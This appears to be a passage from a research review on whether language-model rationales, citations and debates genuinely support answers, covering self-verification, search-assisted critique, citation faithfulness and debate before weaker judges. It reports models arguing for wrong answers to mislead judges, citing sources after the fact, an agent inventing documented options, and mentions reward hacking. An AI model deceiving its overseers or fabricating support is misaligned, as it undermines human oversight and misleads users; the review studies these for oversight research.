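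Sun and colleagues tested whether the scores detect the right faults by damaging 2,000 rationales in known ways and recording how often each score fell by more than 0.05. The figures are percentages.

| Damage | Soundness | Coverage | Decision support | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented evidence | 90.5 | 24.0 | 19.5 | 89.5 |
| Key issues removed | 30.4 | 64.1 | 47.8 | 67.4 |
| Verdict reversed | 1.0 | 7.0 | 95.5 | 92.0 |

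Each score mainly detects the fault it was built for, which is a good reason to report the scores separately. The combined score also produces a fair number of false alarms. It fell after 16.5 per cent of edits that added a true advantage of the losing response and 20.5 per cent of edits that added true but irrelevant details.

The measurement is weakest at detecting omissions. On 500 human-annotated examples, the model that lists the important issues found only 29 per cent of the issues people had identified. A rationale can therefore get full marks for coverage and still miss most of the issues a person would raise.

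Researchers can also use the scores to test directly whether better reasons improve verdicts. Sun and colleagues trained a Llama judge on verdicts alone, then added pairs of rationales that both reached the right verdict but differed in quality. The share of comparisons that the judge got right in both orders of presentation rose from 46.7 to 52.9 per cent on one benchmark and from 39.1 to 42.6 per cent on another. The added pairs gave the judge no new information about which response was right. They also increased the amount of training, which could explain some of the gain, but the result is what we would expect if the weak form of the claim about reasons were true.

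### Testing a recommendation without reading its reasons

Many questions people ask language models have no agreed right answer, such as whether a laptop or a tablet is better for college students. In *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, Vardi and Sedoc (2026) test how far a model's recommendation on such a question holds up when the question changes. Their "reliance certificate" has four tiers.

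| Tier | What changes | Example | Result if the recommendation reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing; the model answers again | The same question ten more times | No warrant |
| 1 | The wording | Tablet named before laptop | No warrant |
| 2 | A narrower case | Engineering students | Conditional warrant |
| 3 | A broader or related case | High-school students | Basic warrant |

The first tier at which a recommendation reverses determines the category, and a recommendation that passes all four tiers has strong warrant. A reversal for engineering students shows a user where the advice stops applying, but it doesn't make the general recommendation wrong.

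The method was checked against human judgment in several ways. In 23 of 24 cases, a majority of raters agreed that the altered questions were of the intended kind. On 40 questions that experts had already sorted into the four categories, average ratings rose or stayed level from one category to the next for all six models tested, and the trend was statistically significant for five. People also tended to agree more on recommendations with stronger warrant. This correlation was positive for all seven models in the main test and significant for six.

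The certificate is calculated without the rationale, so it measures how stable an answer is, not whether the rationale supports it. A model that has firmly learned the false claim that Tolkien was born in Oxford would answer "the United Kingdom" every time, however the question was worded. The certificate is also strict about chance variation, because a single reversal means no warrant. A model that gives its preferred answer 95 per cent of the time still has a 40 per cent chance of at least one reversal in ten repetitions.

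### Eight more right answers, no better support

Suppose a team tests a debate procedure on 100 questions and grades both the answers and the support for them.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, well supported | 45 | 45 |
| Right answer, poorly supported | 15 | 23 |
| Wrong answer, well supported | 5 | 5 |
| Wrong answer, poorly supported | 35 | 27 |
| **Right answers in total** | **60** | **68** |
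| **Well-supported answers in total** | **50** | **50** |

Accuracy has risen by eight points, but the number of well-supported answers is the same. Eight poorly supported wrong answers have become poorly supported right ones, which could happen if some copies adopted a reliable majority's answer but kept a faulty rationale. If the procedure had also repaired those eight rationales, there would be 53 well-supported right answers and 58 well-supported answers overall.

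An imperfect grader makes that difference hard to see. Suppose it accepts 90 per cent of well-supported answers and 60 per cent of poorly supported ones, roughly Claude's rates on the urology segments. If $w$ answers really are well supported, it will on average report

$$0.9w + 0.6(100 - w) = 60 + 0.3w.$$

The grader reports 75 supported answers both before and after the debate in the table. If the debate had repaired the eight faulty rationales, the grader would report 77.4, so a real gain of eight would look like a gain of 2.4. A team that knows the grader's two rates can correct the count by subtracting 60 and dividing by 0.3, but this also more than triples any random error in the count. If the grader can see the final answers, it may accept the eight faulty rationales more readily now that the answers are correct, and report an improvement in support that never happened.

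## Retrieval and tools as sources of new evidence

Copies of one model have the same training, so a debate between them can only bring up things that each could have produced alone. A search engine can add a premise that none of them had. If a model associates Tolkien only with Oxford, its copies may debate his birthplace for many rounds without getting beyond "the United Kingdom", but a biography that names Bloemfontein gives them new evidence. Calculators and code interpreters are a borderline case because they add no facts about the world and the model could do the same calculation correctly itself, but they avoid the mistakes it might make in calculating.

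A model asked for Tolkien's country of birth can use retrieved documents in three ways when it answers "South Africa". It may repeat the answer from an encyclopaedia that gives his birthplace as what is now South Africa. It may infer the answer by combining a biography that gives the city with an atlas that gives the country. Or it may settle on the answer from memory and then search the documents for something to cite. The reader sees a correct answer and a relevant citation in all three cases, but the cases differ when a document is wrong. A model that repeats the encyclopaedia will repeat its errors, a model that combines two sources has some chance of detecting that they conflict, and a model that adds the citation afterwards will give the same answer whatever the document contains.

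### Checking a draft one fact at a time

Chain-of-Verification, an early method in which a model tests its own draft with questions, uses no outside information, so it is a useful comparison for methods that do. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which ChatGPT includes Hillary Clinton in a list of politicians born in New York. When asked separately where she was born, ChatGPT answers Chicago, and the revised list leaves her out.

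The main ablation varies what is in the prompt when the model answers the questions that test its draft. In the joint version, the prompt includes the draft, and the model tends to repeat the draft's mistakes. The factored version puts each question in a fresh prompt without the draft. A third version adds a step in which the model compares each answer with the draft and marks any conflict. An automatic fact-checker found support for 55.9 per cent of the facts in biographies that Llama 65B wrote without checking. The figure rose to 60.8 per cent with the joint version, 63.7 with the factored version and 71.4 with the comparison step.

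Much of this gain comes from deleting claims. The biographies shrank from 16.6 facts to 12.3. Supported facts fell slightly, from about 9.3 to 8.8, while unsupported ones halved, from about 7.3 to 3.5. On lists of people born in a given city, the best version removed 77 per cent of the wrong names but also 36 per cent of the right ones.

The revised answers are better supported, although the model received no new evidence, because it knew more than it had used. Only about 17 per cent of the names on its lists were right, but it answered about 70 per cent of the separate questions about individual names correctly. The method cannot supply facts the model never learned. PerplexityAI, a search-based assistant, scored only 61.6 overall on the biographies but still did better than the method on very rare facts. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification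 and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), which combines the method with retrieval, warns that without outside data the method may confirm a wrong answer.

### Critique with a search engine

Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *CRITIC*, let the model consult a tool before it criticises its draft. For factual questions the procedure is:

1. The model answers with a step-by-step rationale.
2. It considers whether the answer is plausible and true, and writes a search query.
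3. The software runs the query on Google and adds up to 400 characters from the top page to the prompt. The model can search up to seven times.
4. The model writes a critique and a new answer.
5. The cycle runs up to three times and stops early if the answer stays the same for two corrections in a row.

The ablation removes the search engine, so the model has to write the "evidence" itself. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference, on 500 questions from each dataset.

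| Model and test | First answer | Vote of ten | Critique without search | Critique with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, AmbigNQ | 51.8 | 52.6 | 55.2 | 62.0 |
| ChatGPT, TriviaQA | 72.9 | 75.4 | 73.5 | 75.1 |
| ChatGPT, HotpotQA | 32.7 | 35.8 | 33.1 | 40.3 |
| Text-davinci-003, AmbigNQ | 44.2 | 44.6 | 42.0 | 50.0 |
| Text-davinci-003, TriviaQA | 67.4 | 67.3 | 67.3 | 72.7 |
| Text-davinci-003, HotpotQA | 33.7 | 34.9 | 34.9 | 38.7 |

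Search added between 1.6 and 8 points to critique, and critique with search beat the vote in five of the six comparisons. Critique with search and the vote didn't use equal computation, but a vote can't recover a fact the model doesn't know, so most of the gain probably came from new premises. The ablation may somewhat overstate the value of search, because a model without search can mislead itself by inventing evidence.

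As Kamoi and colleagues argue, a fair test of critique would also let the model use the search engine for its first answer. Gou and colleagues ran this comparison with ReAct, a method in which the model searches while it reasons. Adding critique raised ChatGPT's score from 52.0 to 60.4 on AmbigNQ and from 63.7 to 75.5 on TriviaQA, but lowered it from 39.1 to 37.9 on HotpotQA. Most of the TriviaQA gain only made up for a drop caused by the first round of searching, since ChatGPT scored 72.9 without search.

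The tool mattered less in arithmetic, where the draft is a Python program and an interpreter returns its output or an error message. On word problems with tables, ChatGPT's score rose from 75.0 to 89.0 per cent with this feedback and to 87.0 per cent without it. A computer ran the final program in both cases, so even the answers produced without feedback were calculated by computer.

### Faulty reasons behind right answers

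The CRITIC results measure final answers. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) also scored the reasoning, using 10,734 rationales from three models with seven or eight billion parameters. Each model answered about 300 questions from each of GSM8K, HotpotQA and the ARC science questions under four conditions: a plain prompt, a prompt with helpful context, a request to review its own reasoning, and an instruction to verify each step.

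Judge models scored each step 1 if it was correct, 0.5 if partly flawed and 0 if wrong. The Reasoning Integrity Score is the average over the steps, and a rationale that scores below 0.8 counts as flawed. In one example, a model asked for 15 per cent of 80 multiplies 80 by 0.2 and gets 12. The answer is right, but the model should have multiplied by 0.15, and 80 times 0.2 is 16. The table gives the percentage of right answers that had flawed rationales.

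| Test | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 45.8 | 47.0 | 61.4 |
| GSM8K | 44.3 | 59.2 | 62.7 |
| HotpotQA | 60.5 | 59.4 | 83.8 |
| Average of the three | 50.2 | 55.2 | 69.3 |

Advani measured the effect of each intervention with Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Context raised reasoning scores by 0.51 to 0.93 on HotpotQA and by 0.23 to 0.43 on GSM8K, and made almost no difference on ARC. Self-critique and step-by-step verification lowered scores in 78 per cent of cases, by about 0.15 on average.

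The comparison is lopsided because the context didn't come from a search. On HotpotQA it was the sentences that support the right answer, and on the other two sets it was a breakdown of the correct solution. A model given a worked solution should reason better than one that has to find its own mistakes. Advani acknowledges that the result is an upper limit on what retrieval can do.

The scoring may also favour retrieval. Under a prompt in the appendix, the judge checks whether the context fully supports the step, so a step copied from the context passes automatically, while a correct step from the model's own knowledge may fail. This would inflate both the rate of flawed reasoning and the benefit of context.

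The score's validation doesn't settle this. The judges' agreement on 500 steps had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.657, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. But all the judges were language models, so this doesn't show that experts would agree with them. The main text and the appendix also give different judges and scales. The threshold has an odd effect too, because a rationale with one wrong step out of four (0.75) counts as flawed, but a rationale with one wrong step out of six (0.83) doesn't.

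Other studies have found that judge models both flag sound steps and miss real errors. In *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, an expert reviewed 15 steps that a judge had flagged inside correct answers and found only 7 real errors. Even with an added arithmetic check, the judge found only 36 per cent of the flawed steps there. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) gives examples of evaluators awarding full marks to rationales with scrambled or missing steps because the final answer was right. The true share of flawed rationales could therefore be well below or well above Advani's range of 50 to 69 per cent.

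It's also unclear how far the findings extend to larger models. Advani notes that self-critique may work better at 70 billion parameters or more. The rate of flawed reasoning may change too. Wang and colleagues had a jury examine correct answers by Nemotron-3-Super, a much stronger model, and the jury flagged about a third of them, though on different problems and by a different standard.

### Responding to good and bad evidence

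Real searches return useful, irrelevant and mistaken passages, so a model needs to respond differently to each. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested whether models do this by giving GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o various texts with the same question and asking for an answer and a confidence level. The "coincidental" texts reach the right answer by a guess or a vague memory. The table shows confidence, then accuracy, on science questions, in per cent.

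| Text supplied | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 / 67.0 | 92.5 / 73.0 |
| Correct and relevant | 94.3 / 84.1 | 98.6 / 91.5 |
| Irrelevant | 71.4 / 53.0 | 86.1 / 70.0 |
| Conflicting with the true evidence | 82.7 / 57.2 | 87.5 / 67.5 |
| Coincidental | 83.5 / 85.4 | 90.2 / 88.0 |

Good evidence raised both confidence and accuracy, as it should. Irrelevant text lowered GPT-3.5's confidence and accuracy by about 14 points each, although it gave no reason to change confidence. Irrelevant passages from the same field did more harm than those from a completely different field. This is a problem for retrieval because a search engine selects text that resembles the question, so any irrelevant passages it returns are likely to be on a similar subject.

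The coincidental texts supply an answer without good grounds for it. They raised accuracy about as much as real evidence did, so a measure of accuracy alone would rate the two about equally. The models' stated confidence rightly didn't rise, but confidence estimated from token probabilities or repeated sampling rose slightly.

False evidence can also make a model more confident. With no added evidence in the prompt, GPT-3.5 answered 7.8 per cent of GSM8K problems correctly and reported 74 per cent confidence. When the prompt included a conflicting explanation, its accuracy fell to 2.3 per cent and its confidence rose to 93 per cent. Newer models may handle bad evidence better. GPT-4o's confidence fell from 92 to 88 per cent in the same test, though it was right only 17 per cent of the time.

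### Debate between documents

Debate is more useful when agents have read conflicting documents than when they are copies with the same information. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) proposes a method in which each agent answers from a single document, then debates the evidence with the others and revises its answer over several rounds. An agent's message can contain a fact that the others haven't read, so the counting model of debate, in which messages bring no new information on average, doesn't fit this method.

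How to resolve a disagreement depends on its cause. Suppose a search for "Tolkien's birthplace" returns a biography that gives Bloemfontein, a forum post that gives Oxford, and a page about his son Christopher, who was born in Leeds. The biography and the forum post conflict, so the agents need to work out which is wrong. The page about Christopher may be accurate but answer a different question. The paper's example of this ambiguity is a query about Michael Jordan, a name that several people share.

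Giving each document its own agent also risks counting one piece of evidence several times. If four websites copied the Oxford error from one another, their agents would form a majority of four. The agent with the biography would need to persuade them by argument, and experiments with ordinary debates suggest that lone dissenters often fail. A good control is therefore a single model that reads all the documents at once.

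### Citations the answer may not rest on

Citation precision and recall measure whether a cited passage supports a claim. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful only if the passage also had a causal effect on the claim. They use the term post-rationalisation for cases where a model answers from memory and then finds a matching document. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) describes citation faithfulness as a critical but unverified assumption.

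Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model trained to give cited answers. They copied a short phrase from one of its answers, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to another passage and ran the model again. The model cited the altered passage in 12 per cent of cases when they picked the passage at random, 57 per cent when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55 per cent when the model had already cited it for something else.

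These rates need a control, because the model might have cited the same passages without the added phrase. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added a control and repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B. The control rate was 100 per cent for passages the model had already cited for another sentence, so a high citation rate after planting is not evidence of post-rationalisation for those passages. The control rate was zero by design for relevant passages the model had not cited. After four words were planted in these, the model cited them for 14.0, 9.1 and 14.8 per cent of claims on three Wikipedia-based datasets, and for 2.9 per cent on a set of web texts. Khan and Bhuyan summarise the Wikipedia results as about one in seven, but the pooled rate is closer to one in eight.

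In one case, Qwen correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode. Qwen gave the same answer but cited the summary instead of the article, which was still in the prompt.

The test shows that shared wording can determine a citation, which is a reason to doubt that citations record where an answer came from. It doesn't show that the answer came from memory, since Qwen may have read the article and then cited the wrong passage. Khan and Bhuyan also point out that the planted words are in the altered passage, so citing it could be a clumsy way of following the instruction to use only the passages supplied. An experimenter would have to change the actor's name in the article to find out whether the answer depends on it.

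Training for correct answers didn't fix the problem. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that developers had trained from the same Qwen model with rewards based mainly on the final answer. Two were indistinguishable from the original, and the third did slightly worse, with a statistically significant difference on one dataset. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about seven points or more, and it gave the agents fixed passages instead of letting them search.

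### Citations in search and research assistants

Audits of search and research assistants mostly check whether the cited page supports the claim, not whether the answer depends on that page. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) quotes results from the FACT evaluation, in which citation accuracy ranged from 78 per cent for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94 per cent for Claude with search.

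Full support is rarer in biomedical research. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) covers 4,649 citations of real papers and trial records by three models answering unsettled research questions. A judge model rated 37.4 per cent of the cited works as fully supporting the claim, 46.7 per cent as partly supporting it and 15.9 per cent as not supporting it. A second judge rated 10.6 per cent as not supporting it. Both read only titles and abstracts, so they could have missed support in the body of a paper.

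*Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) confirms that the amount of text read matters, because reading only the start of a cited passage makes the rate of unsupported citations look several times higher. Automatic checkers can also be too lenient. A checker set to catch 90 per cent of artificial mismatches caught only 37 per cent of the claims that people had labelled as unsupported.

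When several agents write a report together, a false claim can become harder to check at each stage. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) describes a case in which a research agent invented a procedure for "scheduled autoscaling" on a Google cloud service, including command-line options. The agent cited the official documentation, which contains no such options. The claim then reached the next stage in vaguer wording, with the citation still attached.

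An answer can also have better support than its citations suggest. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a sizeable share of claims were supported by pages the assistant had retrieved but not cited. In ChatGPT's answers, these claims scored nearly as high for factual accuracy (3.33) as claims with their source cited beside them (3.47). Conversely, a long list of sources may add little. *DeepTRACE* (2025) measures how many of the listed sources an answer needs. In its worked example, three of the five sources would cover every supported statement, so the other two help only if they provide independent confirmation.

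### When a source improves support

Retrieval improves the support for an answer when it adds a relevant true premise that was missing from the reasons. This can happen even if the model adds the source after choosing its answer. A user who reads "South Africa" and then finds Bloemfontein in the cited biography has a good reason to believe the answer, however the model arrived at it. But a source added this late can't correct a mistake in the answer.

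Suppose a model answers 100 questions from memory, gets 70 right, and then looks for citations. It finds supporting passages for 65 of the right answers. For 20 of the 30 wrong ones, it finds passages that share some wording with the answer but don't support it. Accuracy is still 70 per cent, but 65 answers now have real support and 20 only look better supported. A reader who never opens the passages learns little from the citations, since 76 per cent of the cited answers are right, compared with 70 per cent of all answers. Checking each passage would identify the 65 supported answers. If the model had read the passages before answering, it might also have corrected some of its 30 mistakes.

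## Debate and critique before a judge who knows less

A reader can open a cited page and see whether it supports the claim, but only if there is a page to cite and the reader can understand it. Irving and colleagues designed judged debate for questions that can't be checked this way.

This setting is a more direct test than the others of whether reasons support an answer, because the judge can't work out the answer alone. A judge who is more accurate after hearing the arguments either checked something in them or trusted whoever made them. Trust alone can raise accuracy when the arguer chooses its own answer. But when the experimenter assigns opposite answers to two copies of one model, the judge has no reason to trust one copy more than the other, and a judge relying on trust would be right 50 per cent of the time.

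A gain with assigned sides is therefore better evidence that the arguments mattered, though not proof. *AI Debaters Are More Persuasive When Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro and colleagues, 2025) reported that models argue better for what they believe, so a judge might pick the true answer because its defender sounded more fluent, without checking any premise.

### Trials with a hidden text

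The first trials found no benefit from debate. Parrish and colleagues published *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* in 2022, and a two-turn follow-up had the same result. People wrote arguments about questions from QuALITY, a reading test on long texts, and other people judged the arguments. The debates were short, and the judges did not have full access to the text.

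In 2023 Michael and colleagues let the debaters read the whole text and hid it from the judge, and this time debate beat consultancy. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) report in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (training on rewards that another model assigns) that the benefit appeared with strong human debaters but not with GPT-4 debaters.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found a clear benefit with models as debaters. They asked the judge to choose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one on hard QuALITY questions about science-fiction stories. In debate, two copies of GPT-4-Turbo with access to the story argued for opposite answers over three rounds. In consultancy, a single copy argued for the wrong answer half the time. Each format allowed 900 words in total, so the benefit of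 debate didn't come from giving the judge more to read. The table shows the percentage of right answers.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | With the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 48 | 54 | 76 | 92.5 |
| People | 60 | 78 | 88 | about 89 |

The last figure for people comes from earlier annotators, and Khan and colleagues expect the true value to be higher for the questions they selected.

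A judge who always believed the consultant would score 50 per cent, and the model judges did little better. Human judges resisted bad consultants more often but still struggled with them. Trust in the speaker can't explain the debate scores of 76 and 88 per cent, since both debaters were the same model.

The most likely explanation is the quotations. A tool marked each quote as verified if it matched the story, and the judge was told to trust only verified quotes. A debater defending a false answer could quote selectively but couldn't invent a scene, and the opponent could supply the missing passage. The judge thus gained true premises from a text it hadn't read, much as it would from a search engine. Those premises gave it better support for its answer, but the result shows more about getting evidence to a judge than about whether the judge can follow a difficult argument. Khan and colleagues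 scored answers, so we don't know how much the judges' own reasons improved.

### When the judge can see the whole problem

Kenton and colleagues (2024) extended the tests from texts hidden from the judge to mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. On many of these tasks the judge has the full problem and lacks only the skill to solve it. Debate still did better than consultancy when the consultant was assigned a side, but it didn't consistently beat a judge who answered without help.

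These two results are consistent because a consultant who must defend the wrong answer half the time can lower a judge's score below what it would have been unaided. Debate's advantage over consultancy then shows only that debate misleads the judge less. The judge's unaided score is the more useful control for testing whether the arguments gave it better reasons.

A critic can also help a person without a debate. *Self-Critiquing Models for Assisting Human Evaluators* (Saunders et al., 2022) found that model-written critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024), the work behind OpenAI's CriticGPT, found the same for model-written code. In both studies, the critics sometimes reported problems that didn't exist.

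This kind of criticism suits a weak judge because it shows where to look. Locating an error was the hard part for the models that Tyen and colleagues tested, and people reviewing a long program have similar difficulty. A judge who looks there and sees the bug has their own reason to reject the code, rather than just the critic's word. Without that check, the judge will accept invented bugs as readily as real ones. Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models wrote better critiques but produced work that was harder to criticise, so better critics don't guarantee that the judge can still assess the work.

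### People who start with false beliefs

Judges usually have an opinion before a debate begins. Rahman and colleagues studied this in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025). Carro, Mester and colleagues tested more formats, with 507 participants, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). In their study, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements about a scientific or technical development that most people know little about. One topic was supersonic passenger aircraft, which some participants believed had never existed. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words, and participants chose a statement before and after reading the debate.

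Accuracy in the debate group rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, a statistically significant increase. Among participants with a consultant, it went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, although they became more confident.

The percentages fit groups of 92 and 80 people, so debate produced a net gain of 15 right answers. About half of that gain would have appeared if everyone in the debate group had forgotten their first answer and guessed between the two statements, which would make about half of them right. Chance could also easily explain the difference between the final scores, 53 of 92 and 39 of 80. The trial is encouraging about debate with people, but it's weaker evidence than the headline comparison suggests.

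Answers given with more confidence were somewhat more likely to be right. Among participants who had read a debate, 61 per cent of all answers were right, compared with 74 per cent of those given with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. Combining participants into groups also helped. A group's vote after the debate was right 62.5 per cent of the time, or 65.3 per cent when more confident people's votes counted for more. Letting participants discuss the debate afterwards added nothing, which matches the finding that multi-agent discussion rarely improves on a vote.

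Model judges gave mixed results in the same study. The figures below are the percentages right before and after reading the debates.

| Model judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 | 90.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 78.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3 | 47.5 |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. Most of these judges already knew most of the answers, so debate had more chances to mislead them than to correct them, as self-critique does on questions a model usually gets right. Carro and colleagues also instructed judges to hold false beliefs. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5 to 20.2 per cent but lowered GPT-5.2's from 16.7 to 5.6 per cent. Instructing a model to hold a belief doesn't reproduce a real misconception well, since a model that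 keeps the belief may just be obeying the prompt.

### A critic that is free to agree

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a looser format on code and logic. A rewritten post in June, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, added mathematics. A stronger model, the proposer, writes a solution. A second copy of that model, the critic, decides whether the solution is right and explains why. After further speeches from both, a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. In the control, called open consultancy, only the proposer speaks.

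The code tasks were 976 programming-competition problems. The logic tasks came from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids and applies it to a new one. The mathematics tasks came from three collections of olympiad-level problems.

The main score is macro-F1. For each of the two verdicts, "correct" and "incorrect", it combines precision $P$ (the share of those verdicts that are true) and recall $R$ (the share of such solutions that receive the verdict), then averages the two results:

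$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}, \qquad \text{macro-}F_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(F_1^{\text{correct}} + F_1^{\text{incorrect}}\right).$$

In the table, "solution only" means the judge saw no defence or criticism, and "first critique" means it saw the solution and the critic's opening statement. These two columns and the "consultancy" and "full debate" columns give macro-F1 in per cent. The last column gives the change in accuracy from consultancy to full debate, in percentage points.

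| Task | Debater / judge | Solution only | Consultancy | First critique | Full debate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 | +10.8 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 | +10.9 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 | +2.5 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 | +5.0 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 | +1.5 |
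| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 | +7.6 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 | +1.3 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 | +0.6 |

Debate was significantly more accurate than consultancy in five of the eight pairings. The exceptions were gpt-oss on code and the weakest Qwen pair on both of its tasks.

One of the five gains disappears when the control is the solution alone. On mathematics, the gpt-oss judge scored 75.0 with that control, 68.2 when the proposer's defence was added, and 74.6 with debate. The critic only offset the harm done by the defence. In the other four pairings, debate beat both controls, by the smallest margin for Qwen on mathematics.

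The largest gains came from rejecting wrong solutions. In the three pairings that improved in the original code and logic tests, debate cut the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted by 7.3 to 10 percentage points and left the share of right solutions it rejected about the same. The critic often gave a specific counterexample, such as an input on which the program fails or a grid that breaks the proposed rule. A judge can check either of these without being able to solve the problem.

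Some of the figures depend on the set-up. With a simpler prompt for the judge, debate's lead over consultancy for the larger Qwen pair on code shrank from 14.0 to 7.3 points of macro-F1, because consultancy improved. Extra computation is less likely to explain debate's lead on code, since two independent consultants didn't close the gap. Elasky and colleagues did not run that control on the logic tasks.

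### Checking the critic or trusting it

A judge could have benefited from the critic by testing its objections or by adopting its verdict. Elasky and colleagues looked at how often the judge was right when the critic was right and when the critic was wrong.

| Debater / judge | Judge recall, critic right | Judge recall, critic wrong |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.903 | 0.564 |
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.875 | 0.466 |
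| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.775 | 0.522 |

They conclude that much of the benefit probably comes from the critic being the better classifier, and that the judge is "likely just rubber stamping". A judge that successfully tested every objection would do about equally well whether the critic was right or wrong. The larger Qwen judge fell below one half when its critic was wrong, although it was prompted to verify the solution itself.

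A judge that always trusted the critic would score 1 and 0, however, and none of the judges is close to that. Since both the critic and the judge give a yes-or-no verdict, a judge that is right when the critic is wrong must have disagreed with it. The larger Qwen judge disagreed with a wrong critic 46.6 per cent of the time and with a right one 12.5 per cent of the time. Its agreement was therefore weak evidence that the critic was right, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.6.

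The gap between the columns may also overstate how much the judge trusts the critic, because critics make mistakes on harder problems, where the judge would do worse even without the critique. The post warns that this makes comparisons between pairs unreliable, but it also affects the comparison within each pair.

In the preprint's pairings where debate helped, the judge's macro-F1 ended within three points of the critic's own, as it would if the judge had copied the critic. Debate helped only where the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The critic was slightly worse than the judge for gpt-oss on code, and the two were level for the weakest Qwen pair, so in those cases the judge had nothing to gain by deferring to the critic.

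The transcripts suggest more checking. Elasky and colleagues used a questionnaire to score the judges' written responses, partly on whether the judge had worked anything out for itself. Among right verdicts on code, the larger Qwen judge had done so in 98 per cent of debates. The gpt-oss judge had done so in 82 per cent of consultancies but only 31 per cent of debates, where it mostly summarised what the critic had written. That drop is a clear sign that the gpt-oss judge was taking the critic's claims on trust.

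A high rate of written checking is harder to interpret, because a judge can write out a derivation that its verdict doesn't depend on, as reasoning models sometimes do in their own traces. These rates also cover only correct verdicts and don't separate out cases where the critic was wrong, so they can't show how often a check caught a critic's error. A useful control would show the judge the critic's verdict without the reasons. If the judge did as well with the verdict alone, the reasons would have contributed nothing to the gain.

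### Objections to the design and the score

In the comments on the post, a researcher who had worked on earlier debate trials objected that the format isn't adversarial and sounds like "a scaffolded grader", meaning a judge with a helper. Scalable oversight has to work when a model is trying to win with a false answer, and a critic that is allowed to agree doesn't test whether it does. Elasky and colleagues accepted the description of the format in their reply. They chose it to make the comparison with open consultancy fair, and they want to test both versions under training.

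The objection also matters for whether judges improve because of the reasons they are given. A critic that chooses its own side can be worth trusting, so a judge can improve just by deferring to it. A judge can't improve this way when the sides are assigned, as in the trial by Khan and colleagues. That older study is therefore better evidence that judges can use the content of arguments, even though its models are weaker and its judges needed the hidden text.

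Another commenter pointed out that every critic came from the same model family as its judge. Related models may understand each other's explanations better, which would help debate, or they may miss the same errors. Elasky and colleagues thought the second was more likely and planned to test critics and judges from different families.

Macro-F1 favours a judge that gives both verdicts often. If half of all solutions are right, a judge that accepts half of them at random scores 50 per cent, while one that accepts nine in ten at random scores about 40. Consultancy makes judges more likely to agree, so debate could score higher than consultancy even if neither judge can tell right solutions from wrong ones.

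According to a calculation in the reply, random judges with the same acceptance rates as the real ones would score 49.8 under debate and 48.7 under consultancy for the larger Qwen pair on code, so the bias accounts for about one point of a 14-point gap. Elasky and colleagues also recomputed the results with Youden's $J$, the share of right solutions accepted minus the share of wrong ones accepted. $J$ is zero for any random judge. The gain remained significant on this measure in all five pairings.

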